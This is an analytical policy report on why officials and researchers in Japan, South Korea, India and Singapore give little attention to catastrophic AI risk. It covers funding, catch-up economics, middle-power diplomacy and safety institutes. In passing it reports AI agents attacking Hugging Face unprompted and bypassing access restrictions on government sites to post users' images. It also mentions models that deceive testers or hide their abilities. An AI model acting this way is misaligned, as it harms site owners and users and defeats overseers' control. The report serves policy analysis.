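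The executive branch still framed AI policy in terms of responsible AI. On 12 November President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed an order that adopts a national governance framework and creates a National AI Council. SunStar's *Marcos signs EO for AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists the council's tasks, including trustworthy data, digital skills, infrastructure and investment, and quotes a spokeswoman on responsible, safe and ethical use, but does not mention catastrophic risk. One researcher may have put a phrase into a resolution, but it had not become a government priority by the end of the year.

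### Whether money or concern came first

Growth after a grant does not show that the grant caused it, because donors choose places where people are already interested. Dates give some indication of whether the interest or the grant came first.

| Place | First groups and official mentions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | MIRI in 2000, the Oxford institute in 2005 | Small private donations at first; large grants from 2015 and 2016 |
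| Japan | Gatherings from 2018; AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023; state institute in February 2024 | A few short research grants; in 2026, only venue costs among Koskinen's contacts |
| Philippines | Cayetano's Senate bill in July 2025; Ferrer's resolution later | Small donations to effective altruists, at an unknown date |
| Asia as a region | AI Safety Asia in 2024 | $100,000 for an event in February 2026 |

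In Britain and the United States, the ideas came about a decade before the large grants, and the field expanded quickly once the money arrived. In Japan, the ideas have also come first, but large grants have not yet followed. Volunteers there held about 80 events in a year and taught ARENA, a technical course in AI safety, with hardly any paid staff. This contradicts the strict version of the funding explanation, in which concern grows only after grants arrive. It better fits a weaker version, in which funding determines how many interested people can stay in the field long enough to become specialists.

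Money may also follow official interest. FAR.AI opened its Singapore office within weeks of Singapore publishing its updated research priorities for AI safety. Ajay mentions the two events together and adds "causal or not". Donors and non-profits have good reason to go where officials are already receptive. If they do, comparing countries would overstate the effect of grants, because the countries that received them were already the most interested.

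Early interest in AI risk attracted large donors in California and Oxford but not in Tokyo, and one possible reason is personal contact. Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Japanese volunteers in 2018 had no comparable way to meet such a wealthy donor. The funding explanation therefore overlaps with the one based on distance from frontier labs, since donors, researchers and company founders belonged to the same social circles.

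The culture of the AI safety field may also matter here. Campos and Schiff trace it to transhumanism (the belief that humanity should use technology to transcend its biological limits), utilitarian philosophy and the online rationalist community, which tries to improve how people reason. They cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". A researcher in Seoul or Naples could accept the arguments about catastrophic risk and still find the field's habits of speech and thought foreign. On this view, the culture that needs explaining is that of the donors and their circle, rather than Asian traditions such as Shinto or Confucianism.

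The expected rise in Coefficient Giving's spending could provide a better test. Koskinen hopes that funders will have more money after a rumoured stock market listing of Anthropic, whatever happens to Japanese concern in the meantime. If Japan then receives its $2.1 million, Koskinen expects about 40 new posts, while Ajay's argument implies that little else would change. The number of posts will rise almost automatically with funding, so a more informative test would be whether, two years later, the new staff still work on catastrophic risk and any Japanese ministry has used their research.

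## Catch-up economics and resistance to rules that slow development

Researchers with secure salaries still have to persuade ministers, many of whom put economic growth first. Ministers in countries behind the frontier can argue that slowing AI development would hurt their countries more than the leading ones and make the world little safer. Economists developed much of this argument long before AI, while studying how poorer countries industrialised.

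### Late developers

In the 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries which industrialise late develop differently from the leaders. They can borrow technology that others took decades to invent, so the further behind they are, the more they can gain and the faster they grow once growth starts. But by the time Germany and Russia industrialised, the most productive factories had become too expensive for ordinary savers and companies to finance, so large banks paid for them in Germany and the state did in Russia. Gerschenkron thought that late developers also needed a rousing idea to justify the sacrifices. South Korea's aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers could serve that purpose, so the catch-up explanation isn't purely structural.

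Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) describes how South Korean companies grew by learning to use and improve foreign technology. The government gave them cheap loans and protection but demanded results in return, especially exports, and let some badly run companies fail. Catch-up policy can therefore include strict conditions if they make companies more competitive. Such a policy would accommodate a safety test that helps a Korean model sell abroad, but not a limit on training.

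In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), Ha-Joon Chang argues that Britain and the United States grew rich behind high tariffs and then urged free trade on everyone else. By his figures, the average American tariff on manufactured imports was still 40 to 50 per cent in 1875. He also argues that rich countries built institutions such as patent protection and central banks slowly, but now expect poor countries to have them early in their development.

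Korean commentators applied the same idea to AI in 2026. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the science and technology university KAIST, told Seoul Shinmun that calls for a slowdown combined real worry with the leading companies' wish to protect their position. The newspaper described this as a kind of "kicking away the ladder". A writer for OhmyNews pointed out that a company that slows alone loses ground, whereas companies that slow together can all save on training costs. The writer added that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, but admitted to only guessing at their motives.

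The comparison with tariffs works best if the danger from AI is small. A poor country's tariff won't cause a disaster in a rich one, but an AI system that escapes its operators' control could do damage anywhere. The cases also differ because a leading country that accepts limits on AI development slows itself, whereas Britain gave up its tariffs once its industries no longer needed them.

### A two-country example

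Suppose a leading country and a follower each decide whether to keep pace or slow down. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each country would lose 200 units in an AI catastrophe. The leader's models add 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe if the leader keeps pace, and 4 if it slows. The follower's weaker models add 1 point if it keeps pace and nothing if it slows.

The leader gains 40 units of growth by keeping pace, and the follower gains 30. Slowing reduces the follower's growth by 10 units. It reduces the leader's growth by 10 if the follower also slows, but by 14 if the follower keeps going and narrows the leader's lead. The table shows each country's growth minus its expected loss from catastrophe.

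| | Leader keeps pace | Leader slows |
|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps pace | Follower 8, leader 18 | Follower 20, leader 16 |
| Follower slows | Follower 0, leader 20 | Follower 12, leader 22 |

If both keep pace, the chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent and each has an expected loss of 22 units. A follower that slows gives up 10 units of growth to reduce its expected loss by 2. It does better by keeping pace whatever the leader does, netting 8 units instead of 0 if the leader keeps pace and 20 instead of 12 if the leader slows. The follower fears catastrophe as much as the leader does, since both put the loss at 200 units and agree on the probabilities.

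The follower's choice changes if its own models become dangerous. If keeping pace would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points, the follower should slow down even if nobody else does, because the expected loss it avoids is greater than the 10 units it gives up.

A joint slowdown can change it too. Slowing saves the leader 12 units, but the leader loses 10 by slowing if the follower also slows and 14 if it doesn't, so the leader will slow only if the follower does. Both countries are 4 units better off slowing together than racing. But once the leader has slowed, the follower gains by speeding up again, so the agreement needs a way to check compliance. The follower must also be important enough to influence the leader's choice, which may be true of China but seems less likely for South Korea.

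A joint slowdown saves a follower 14 units, but the follower would still refuse if it expected to lose more than that, for example because a pause would make its inferior position permanent.

A follower can still gain from testing the AI systems used within its borders. Suppose these systems have a 10 per cent chance of causing a local accident costing 40 units, and a testing programme costing 1 unit halves that chance. The programme reduces the expected loss by 2 units, so the follower should pay for it. A country reasoning this way would test AI systems but refuse to slow development, which is close to what South Korea's government proposed in the autumn of 2026.

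### "Speed responsibility"

Anthropic's chief executive opened the argument on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

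He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

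The Anthropic co-founder didn't use "pacing" to mean halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

The outside evaluators would help with the checking that a joint slowdown needs. But Amodei also said that pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he backed limits on chip exports to China and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Distillation is a cheap way to borrow technology, much like the advantage Gerschenkron thought late developers enjoyed. The restrictions were aimed at China, but a Korean reader could reasonably doubt that a slowdown on these terms would help anyone catch up.

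Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and a deputy prime minister, replied on social media four days later. According to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*, he wrote that a leading country adjusting its pace was "an entirely different matter" from a country doing so while catching up and creating new markets. He feared that countries without frontier models would fall behind in industry and national security as well as technology.

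Bae listed unpredictable risks from AI in sensitive uses among the problems that deserved serious thought, according to iNews24, a Korean news site. He headed his post with the slogan that AI needs "speed responsibility", not speed control. He compared AI development to driving, saying that research and industry should press the accelerator but that the car also needs working brakes.

The ministry was already revising its guidelines for "high-impact" AI, Seoul Shinmun reported two days later. The term covers systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and criminal investigation. Officials hoped to finish the revision by January 2027 and promised to publish it by the middle of that year. The guidelines concern uses of AI and would do little about a dangerous model that a laboratory had not yet released.

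The presidential council on AI strategy took up the slogan at a seminar on 1 October. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that AI had become more dangerous but said the important thing was finding a way for Korea to become a leading country, ETNews reports. Lee Won-tae, who chairs the council's security committee, explained that the slogan meant Korea should not delay its frontier models or their use in industry, but that its capacity to test them, report incidents and recover from accidents should grow faster than the risks.

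That is a demanding standard, and the slogan doesn't specify how to measure the two speeds or what the government would do if testing fell behind. If the government held back a Korean model until the testers caught up, speed responsibility would include a form of pacing after all.

Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean AI developer Upstage, was the most uncompromising speaker. He rejected even a joint stop, which he thought would leave Korea crawling along the floor, according to Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea. In the two-country example, this amounts to putting the cost of a joint slowdown above 14. Kim Sung-hoon wanted Korea to move safely but very fast towards self-improving superintelligence. iNews24 adds that he would consider pacing development only after Korea had such technology.

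Kim Sung-hoon's order of events has a serious problem. Self-improvement is one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that American law set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. If Amodei is right about the danger, Korea's own models would justify slowing down before Korea began to consider it. Kim also sells AI models, so a slowdown would directly affect his company.

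The government is aiming for much larger models too. On 6 November, when Seoul's stock market fell 6 per cent amid doubts about AI investment, Bae said Korea should not pause its own investment even if the United States did, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. He wanted a domestic frontier model 10 or 20 times the size of existing government-backed ones. If size means training computation, a tenfold increase would take any model above 10^25 operations past the 10^26 threshold. Schwab and colleagues had found no Korean developer above that threshold in July. The assumption that only foreign models are dangerous may therefore stop being true within a few years, partly because of Korea's own policy.

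### Disagreement within South Korea

Few of the published Korean critics asked the country to stop developing AI. Kim Dong-won's (2026) news report on the debate, *200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*, describes calls to continue research but strengthen safeguards once a model reaches the market and acts on people's behalf. The headline compares this to a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour but must keep to 100 on the road.

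Other critics wanted rules with consequences for companies. Min Na-ri, a reporter writing in Seoul Shinmun, argued that a way to check companies' promises was needed more than stronger warnings. OpenAI's agents had bypassed access restrictions on government websites and posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and the company took about three months to tell the Australian government. Min wanted Korea to decide what counts as an incident, when companies must report it and how they should be held accountable for broken promises.

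Ha Min-hoe, a management consultant, argued in Newspim that a country that is behind in AI need not stop because the leader talks of braking. Korean private investment in AI was less than 1 per cent of the American figure in 2025. But no country yet leads in what she called brake technology, the testing and control of AI agents, and she thought Korea could. She pointed out that Korean law requires incident reports only for very large models, which leaves out most agents in use. She wanted to extend the requirement to agents and let companies report near misses without fear of punishment, as in aviation.

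The Korea Times editorial *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* gave the strongest support for slowing AI development. It urged the government to review its safeguards and help Washington and Beijing coordinate. A country with ties to both might do more good by helping them coordinate than by slowing its own developers, since the United States and China build most of the strongest models.

Civil society groups had attacked the government's emphasis on speed months before Amodei's essay. In January they complained that officials had published 98 planned AI tasks and allowed only 20 days for comments, 12 of them working days, according to Herald Business. One campaigner said that intelligent cameras in some Seoul districts made correct detections in fewer than one case in five, yet the public sector was expanding its use of AI. The groups said they accepted the need for rapid development but wanted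 democratic control over it.

In February, the campaign group Cultural Action accused the South Korean government of empty "technological optimism", and unions demanded a say over Hyundai's plan to put humanoid robots in its factories, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. Six days later Ha Jung-woo, then the president's senior adviser on AI, met campaigners and told them the government had stressed technology to avoid falling behind in an international race, according to Kukmin Ilbo.

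A coalition of these groups called its November forum "Stop the Runaway AI". The Digital Justice Network, which advertised the event, listed its two themes as public interest and accountability, although the title could suggest a protest against superintelligence. The critics rejected the government's priorities but, like the government, mostly discussed AI in terms of rights, jobs and particular uses.

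### India

India's government has a similar attitude to restriction but different ambitions. Its 2025 guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", which favors responsible innovation over cautious restraint when other things are equal. That preference would not apply if there were a serious danger, but the guidelines give little attention to loss of control.

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series that began at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Summit. The organisers arranged it around the themes of people, planet and progress, with seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, inclusion, science, access to AI resources and economic growth.

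South Korea wants to build frontier models, whereas India expects much of its gain to come from using AI in farming, health care and public services. If Indian companies and public services rely on foreign models, a slowdown in San Francisco also slows India, a loss that the two-country example leaves out. In that example, a follower saves 12 units when the leader slows, so a country with India's ambitions would want the leader to continue only if it expected to lose more than 12 units of growth from the slowdown. That is possible, but clinics and farmers' advice services could probably benefit from existing models for years.

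### Opposition to slowing and awareness of risk

Opposition to a slowdown does not by itself show that a country is motivated by catching up, since a country afraid of losing its lead can want the same policy. Catch-up economics explains well why Seoul and New Delhi resist rules that slow developers, but President Trump, who governs the leading country, also rejected the September call. Quoted in the Korea Times editorial, he said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing accused the Americans of fearmongering.

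European governments behind the frontier have also resisted rules that could slow development. In November 2023, as the EU negotiated its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had their own developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Confucian or animist values can't explain this position. The EU still adopted binding duties for the largest models, which its own companies will have to meet if they grow. The pressure to catch up influenced the law but did not determine the outcome, and Europe's large market probably made regulation seem less costly.

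Catch-up economics explains resistance to rules much better than it explains low awareness of catastrophic risk. Learning about a risk costs far less than slowing development. In the two-country example, 10 of the 11 points of danger come from the leader's models, so a well-informed follower would watch foreign laboratories closely and prepare for accidents. The cost of slowing Japanese developers doesn't explain why Koskinen found existential risk almost unknown among Japanese politicians, or why Korean campaigners who oppose the race spoke mainly about jobs and rights.

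Catch-up thinking could still lower concern indirectly, because people tend to play down a danger when acting on it would be expensive. Lee Kwang-hyung came close to recommending this when he argued that people who fear AI hesitate to study or use it, fall behind their competitors and lose their jobs. On this view, fear has an economic cost, so officials have a reason to discourage it. Lee also doubted that AI was yet a real threat to humanity, though he expected governments to create an international body like the nuclear inspectorate if it became one.

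Ha Jung-woo took a different position at the October seminar, accepting that the danger had grown but still putting development first. As in the two-country example, he can share Amodei's concern but draw a different policy from it. Choi Dae-seon, a professor who heads Soongsil University's AI safety research centre, is another example. He told the seminar that connecting a model to agent software had greatly raised its performance in his cyber-security tests, and that existing legal categories could not manage the risks of frontier AI. He asked for broader testing and ways to block dangerous actions.

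How a country that is behind reacts when the leaders slow down can show whether catch-up logic lowers its concern about catastrophe or only changes its policy. If it is worried, it should welcome the slowdown, which makes it safer and may also narrow the gap. Bae's post and the press accounts of the seminar show little such relief. Korean officials may have considered a catastrophe unlikely. They may also have been worried but doubted that the Americans would really slow down, or expected chip controls and limits on distillation to preserve the gap anyway.

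Commitments that would barely slow development would be a clearer test of a government's concern, because it could not justify refusing them by the need to catch up. South Korea was not among the six governments that signed the Paris Call in November 2026, although much of the declaration resembled what speakers at its own seminar had requested. Its absence would be good evidence of low concern if it had turned down an invitation, but it may never have received one.

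## Middle-power diplomacy and the adoption of frontier safety agendas

A government that refuses to slow its own AI developers may still want to help write international rules. Three weeks before the Paris Call, South Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Cha Ji-hoon, became co-chair of the preparations for a global dialogue on AI governance in May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The other co-chair represents Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, and both countries now influence what governments will discuss.

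### Niche diplomacy

In *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), the political scientists Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal asked how Australia and Canada got results without dominant power. They defined middle powers more by behaviour than by size. Such states build coalitions, seek compromises and work through international institutions. They can start an initiative, gather support for it, or run the institutions and rules that sustain it. In 1986, for example, Australia brought together 14 farm-exporting countries, the Cairns Group, to press for freer agricultural trade in talks dominated by the United States and the European Community.

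When he was Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans used the term "niche diplomacy" for concentrating a small country's effort where it would bring the best return. Norway did this when it hosted secret peace talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 1993. Great powers that distrust each other will sometimes accept from a smaller state a meeting place, a draft or a measurement that they would refuse from a rival.

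On this account, a state chooses a subject because the great powers care about it, few trusted hosts are available, and getting involved takes few resources. Frontier safety met all three conditions in 2023. A government could therefore have taken it up even if it did not fear a catastrophe, and could drop it once the great powers' attention moved elsewhere.

### Summits, institutes and joint tests

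Hosting a summit is the most visible way for a middle power to take part in frontier safety diplomacy. Britain began the series at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Paris and New Delhi followed. Geneva is due to host the next one in June 2027. The host chooses the name and much of the agenda, so it can steer the subject towards its own interests. The "AI Safety Summit" became the "AI Action Summit" in France and the "AI Impact Summit" in India.

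Middle powers can take part in frontier safety work with fewer resources by joining an international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and Kenya joined with the same status as the United States. Members share the work of joint tests. Singapore has no frontier lab, but its institute led half of a 2025 exercise on AI agents, covering leaked information and fraud, while Britain's institute led the tests for cyberattacks.

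Britain shows that a country can attract international interest by providing a trusted service. Its institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Weeks later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

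Singapore has had a smaller reward of the same kind. In September 2026, OpenAI mentioned Singapore's safety institute in an article on safety standards. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, called the mention "encouraging".

### A third-party evaluator for rivals

The most ambitious role a middle power could take is checking the claims of countries that don't trust each other. Before its September 2026 summit with China, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. Such a system would depend on honest reporting, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems.

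On 23 September Kim Myung-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, told ZDNet Korea that his country would step forward if the two powers needed a third country's evaluation. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, described the aim as becoming a "third-party evaluation country". Kim Myung-joo called it a hope and a scenario that ran ahead of events. He thought AI might eventually have a control regime like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and said South Korea should join discussions of AI sanctions and avoid becoming their target. His remark about sanctions concerns South Korea's standing more than the danger of AI.

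He named two requirements, frontier technology and skill in testing. South Korea is closer to having the first. In August 2026 its best model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. That score placed South Korea third among countries, 16 points behind the leader, compared with a gap of 19 points at the previous assessment.

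Testing is the weaker point. His institute rents two of its five servers from a commercial cloud provider, and figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a ruling-party lawmaker, suggest that the institute would struggle to test models with trillions of parameters. It is also part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that Lee wants to give the institute its own budget and hiring powers.

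Access to AI systems is harder to secure. In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which already had agreements with American, British and Japanese institutes. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* reports that the two sides will exchange technical information and develop assessments that reflect the Korean language and society. The agreement is useful, but it doesn't give the institute the right to inspect systems before release, which Kim Myung-joo was still seeking in November.

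The role also depends on which systems need checking. Open-weight models can be tested without an intermediary, as the American institute did in July with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An intermediary would be most useful for systems that a company or an army keeps private, but South Korea is least free to examine those. At a roundtable reported in The Korea Times' *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (2026), the former national security adviser Kim Sung-han said Seoul needed to consult Washington about working with China. He thought cooperation was possible outside the most advanced AI that could serve military purposes or the development of artificial general intelligence.

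In mid-November South Korea also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led pact to protect AI technology and supply chains from "hostile actors". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that many see the pact as an effort to counter China, but also cites a source who warned against reading too much into the text. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt a signatory's neutrality.

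South Korea has some experience of this difficulty. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The United Nations side nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission's inspections at ports of entry ended within three years, after the United Nations side accused the communist side of obstruction. Even so, a joint team that each power partly trusts would be more plausible for AI than a single neutral examiner. Kim Myung-joo seems to prefer something similar. In August he told the British officials who coordinate the institutes' network that South Korea would join actively if the institutes did the work together.

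### Coalitions, and who signs what

As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code asks them to look for dangers such as models that help with biological weapons, copy themselves or train other models. Japan therefore helped put some catastrophic risks into an international text when few of its own politicians were discussing them. The United States and the European Union could both accept the code because it was not binding.

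Later proposals for middle-power coalitions had very different aims. In a 2025 paper, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that middle powers use trade restrictions, and eventually sanctions, to deter any country, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. *Capability club*, published by the European think tank ECFR before the New Delhi summit, instead suggested that the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and others share the cost of developing advanced AI so that no superpower could cut them off from it. A government could join that club without being concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

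In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers, including India, Japan and South Korea, make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 said nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause on his own. Acting as a coalition answers that objection, but carrying out the threat would still harm its members, because their own firms would lose access to any model that failed.

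Norway and Finland organised the broadest statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 20 countries and the European Commission had signed when it appeared on 21 September. It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and asks for mandatory testing before release and for governments to explore a new international institution. Singapore was the only signatory from East, South or Southeast Asia. The table compares this call with the two November declarations, using the first published list of signatories for each.

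| Country | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November | American-led San Francisco Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | No | No | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |

All four Asian governments signed the document led by the United States, but only Singapore signed a safety declaration that the United States did not join. This suggests that American allies see a diplomatic risk in getting ahead of the United States on frontier safety, even when the subject offers prestige. The diplomatic explanation can therefore cover why governments stay quiet as well as why they act, which makes it more realistic but harder to refute.

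A missing signature does not necessarily mean indifference. Britain has the strongest testing institute of the eight in the table but signed neither safety declaration. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain's prime minister nevertheless used his United Nations speech to promise leadership towards a global agreement.

### Signs of sincerity

A state that adopts a safety agenda to gain international standing can make the same speeches as one that fears the risk. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways governments make their intentions credible. They can spend money they cannot get back, or they can tie their hands so that breaking a promise later would harm them. Funding and staff are signals of the first kind, and binding duties are signals of the second.

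An invented example shows why continued funding is stronger evidence that a government is worried than signing a declaration. Suppose a government is equally likely to be worried or merely ambitious. If a worried government would sign a declaration 90 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 80 per cent of the time, a signature raises the chance that it is worried only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a worried government has a 70 per cent chance of continuing to pay for frontier testing after the prestige has gone, and an ambitious one a 20 per cent chance, continued payment raises the chance that it is worried from 50 to 78 per cent.

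Figures from Lee Jeong-heon's office, which was arguing for a larger Korean institute, extend the comparison between Britain and South Korea to Japan and the United States.

| Country | Staff | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | About ₩121.6 billion |
| Japan | 31, rising to 60 in 2026 and eventually about 200 | More than ₩80 billion, after a supplementary budget |
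| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | About ₩23.2 billion |
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | ₩8.9 billion |

Japan's institute has more than three times the budget of its American counterpart, but these figures cover everything the institutes do, so they are better evidence of commitment to testing than of concern about losing control of AI. South Korea's six evaluators are still hard to reconcile with its ambition to mediate between superpowers, because it would need more of them whatever its reasons for taking on that role.

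The evidence from binding law is also mixed. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, as the EU was pausing some of its own rules under American pressure, so Seoul did not simply follow Washington. But the maximum fine for failing to label AI-generated content is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026), while the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its annual revenue for a similar offence. The Korean duties also fall mainly on particular uses of AI, so they commit the government to responsible AI much more than to preventing loss of control.

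Safety can also be commercially rewarding. At an October roundtable reported by ETNews, speakers discussed how South Korea could use "moral leadership" on safety and trust as an advantage in export markets. A company with that motive would want certificates that its foreign customers recognise. It would have little reason to pay for research on models that hide their abilities from testers, unless customers began to ask about this problem.

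### When Washington stopped talking about safety

The prestige of frontier safety fell sharply in 2025, which makes that year a natural test of whether middle powers would keep the safety agendas they had adopted. At the Paris summit in February, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By December the international network of such institutes had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

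The Asian institutes kept their names. India had announced an institute with "safety" in its title days before the Paris summit. Three months after the summit, Singapore went further and published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that included the control of advanced systems.

Descriptions of AI safety work changed, at least in South Korea. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that in October 2025 Kim Myung-joo said the leading institutes were moving from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models to security risks such as malicious use. He was describing other institutes as well as his own, and Britain and the United States had already moved that way. A month later, a Korean delegation in Washington proposed working with an American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), to map AI risks "through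 a national security lens". That phrase is from IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), so it may reflect IST's vocabulary more than the delegation's.

Misuse can also be catastrophic, since an AI system that helps someone make a pandemic could cause mass death. The change of wording therefore moved attention away from loss of control, but not necessarily from catastrophe. The change also seems to have lasted in practice. The tests that Kim Dong-won attributes to the institute's evaluators in September 2026 cover hacking, biological information and ways around safeguards, while his description of Britain's work also includes autonomous behaviour.

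Funding for the safety institutes held up better than the vocabulary of frontier safety. In October 2025 South Korea's Kim Myung-joo expected a sharp increase in his 2026 budget, and Japan's large supplementary budget was for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. Both governments therefore made these plans before the incidents of summer 2026, at a time when frontier safety had little prestige. This counts against the idea that they wanted institutes only for the summits. But they may have wanted them to serve domestic industry, as catch-up economics predicts. Koskinen's complaint that Japan's institute had published no evaluations of frontier models suggests that much of the money supported other work.

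By September 2026 Kim Myung-joo was talking about treaties and evaluations that would help decide whether to control a model. His language had followed the international mood in both directions, though AI agents had also attacked real companies in the meantime.

### How ambition can turn into concern

Governments sometimes come to believe in commitments that they made for other reasons. In their work on human rights, Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink found that governments often begin with tactical concessions to foreign critics, which domestic campaigners can then hold them to. In AI safety, the people who matter most in this process may be inside the government, because a safety institute needs staff.

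A ministry that sets up an institute to gain a seat at a summit needs staff who can talk to their British and American counterparts as equals. These staff attend the joint tests, learn which results worry their colleagues, and may witness a model deceiving its testers. When an incident reaches the news, the minister asks them what it means. They also gain a professional stake in the risk, which can make them persistent but may lead them to exaggerate it.

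Britain is the clearest case. Its institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its researchers' priorities did not change when the institute dropped "safety" from its name. Five months later, in July 2025, it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

The effect depends on whom an institute hires. Specialists in software quality will probably work on that and advise their ministers about reliability. Park Ji-hwan, who runs a Korean company that trains specialists in trustworthy AI, thinks his country should gain influence by trying out international standards in factories and public services. South Korea is well equipped to fill that niche, but doing so would produce experts on deployed systems. Japan plans to grow its institute from 31 staff to about 200, which gives it much more choice over whom to hire. The job descriptions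 will be better evidence of its priorities than the total number of staff.

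## Whether concern is low or only described in other terms

Concern in Asia about catastrophic AI risk may be higher than official documents suggest. Officials and researchers may worry about losing control of AI but write about trust, security or resilience because work framed in those terms is easier to publish. If so, the question is why they choose milder words, and explanations that assume low concern would be mistaken.

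### How worried people could write a calm document

Many official texts need the agreement of everyone involved. Japanese cabinet decisions are unanimous by custom, and ministries settle most disagreements over a draft before it reaches the cabinet. If eight offices had to approve a text, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence about catastrophe, all eight would accept the sentence only 43 per cent of the time, even though on average more than seven would accept it. If each office had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a sentence about trustworthy AI, all eight would accept it 92 per cent of the time.

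The people who write AI safety policy in Asia tend to work for ministries that promote industry. Japan's economy and communications ministries wrote the country's guidelines for AI businesses, and India's electronics ministry appointed the country's AI committee. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority both develops and regulates the digital industry. An official at one of these agencies who worries about loss of control has a reason to present safety as something that helps companies sell. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the head of South Korea's new safety institute promised in November 2024 to remove obstacles for Korean companies going abroad, and called the institute "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency".

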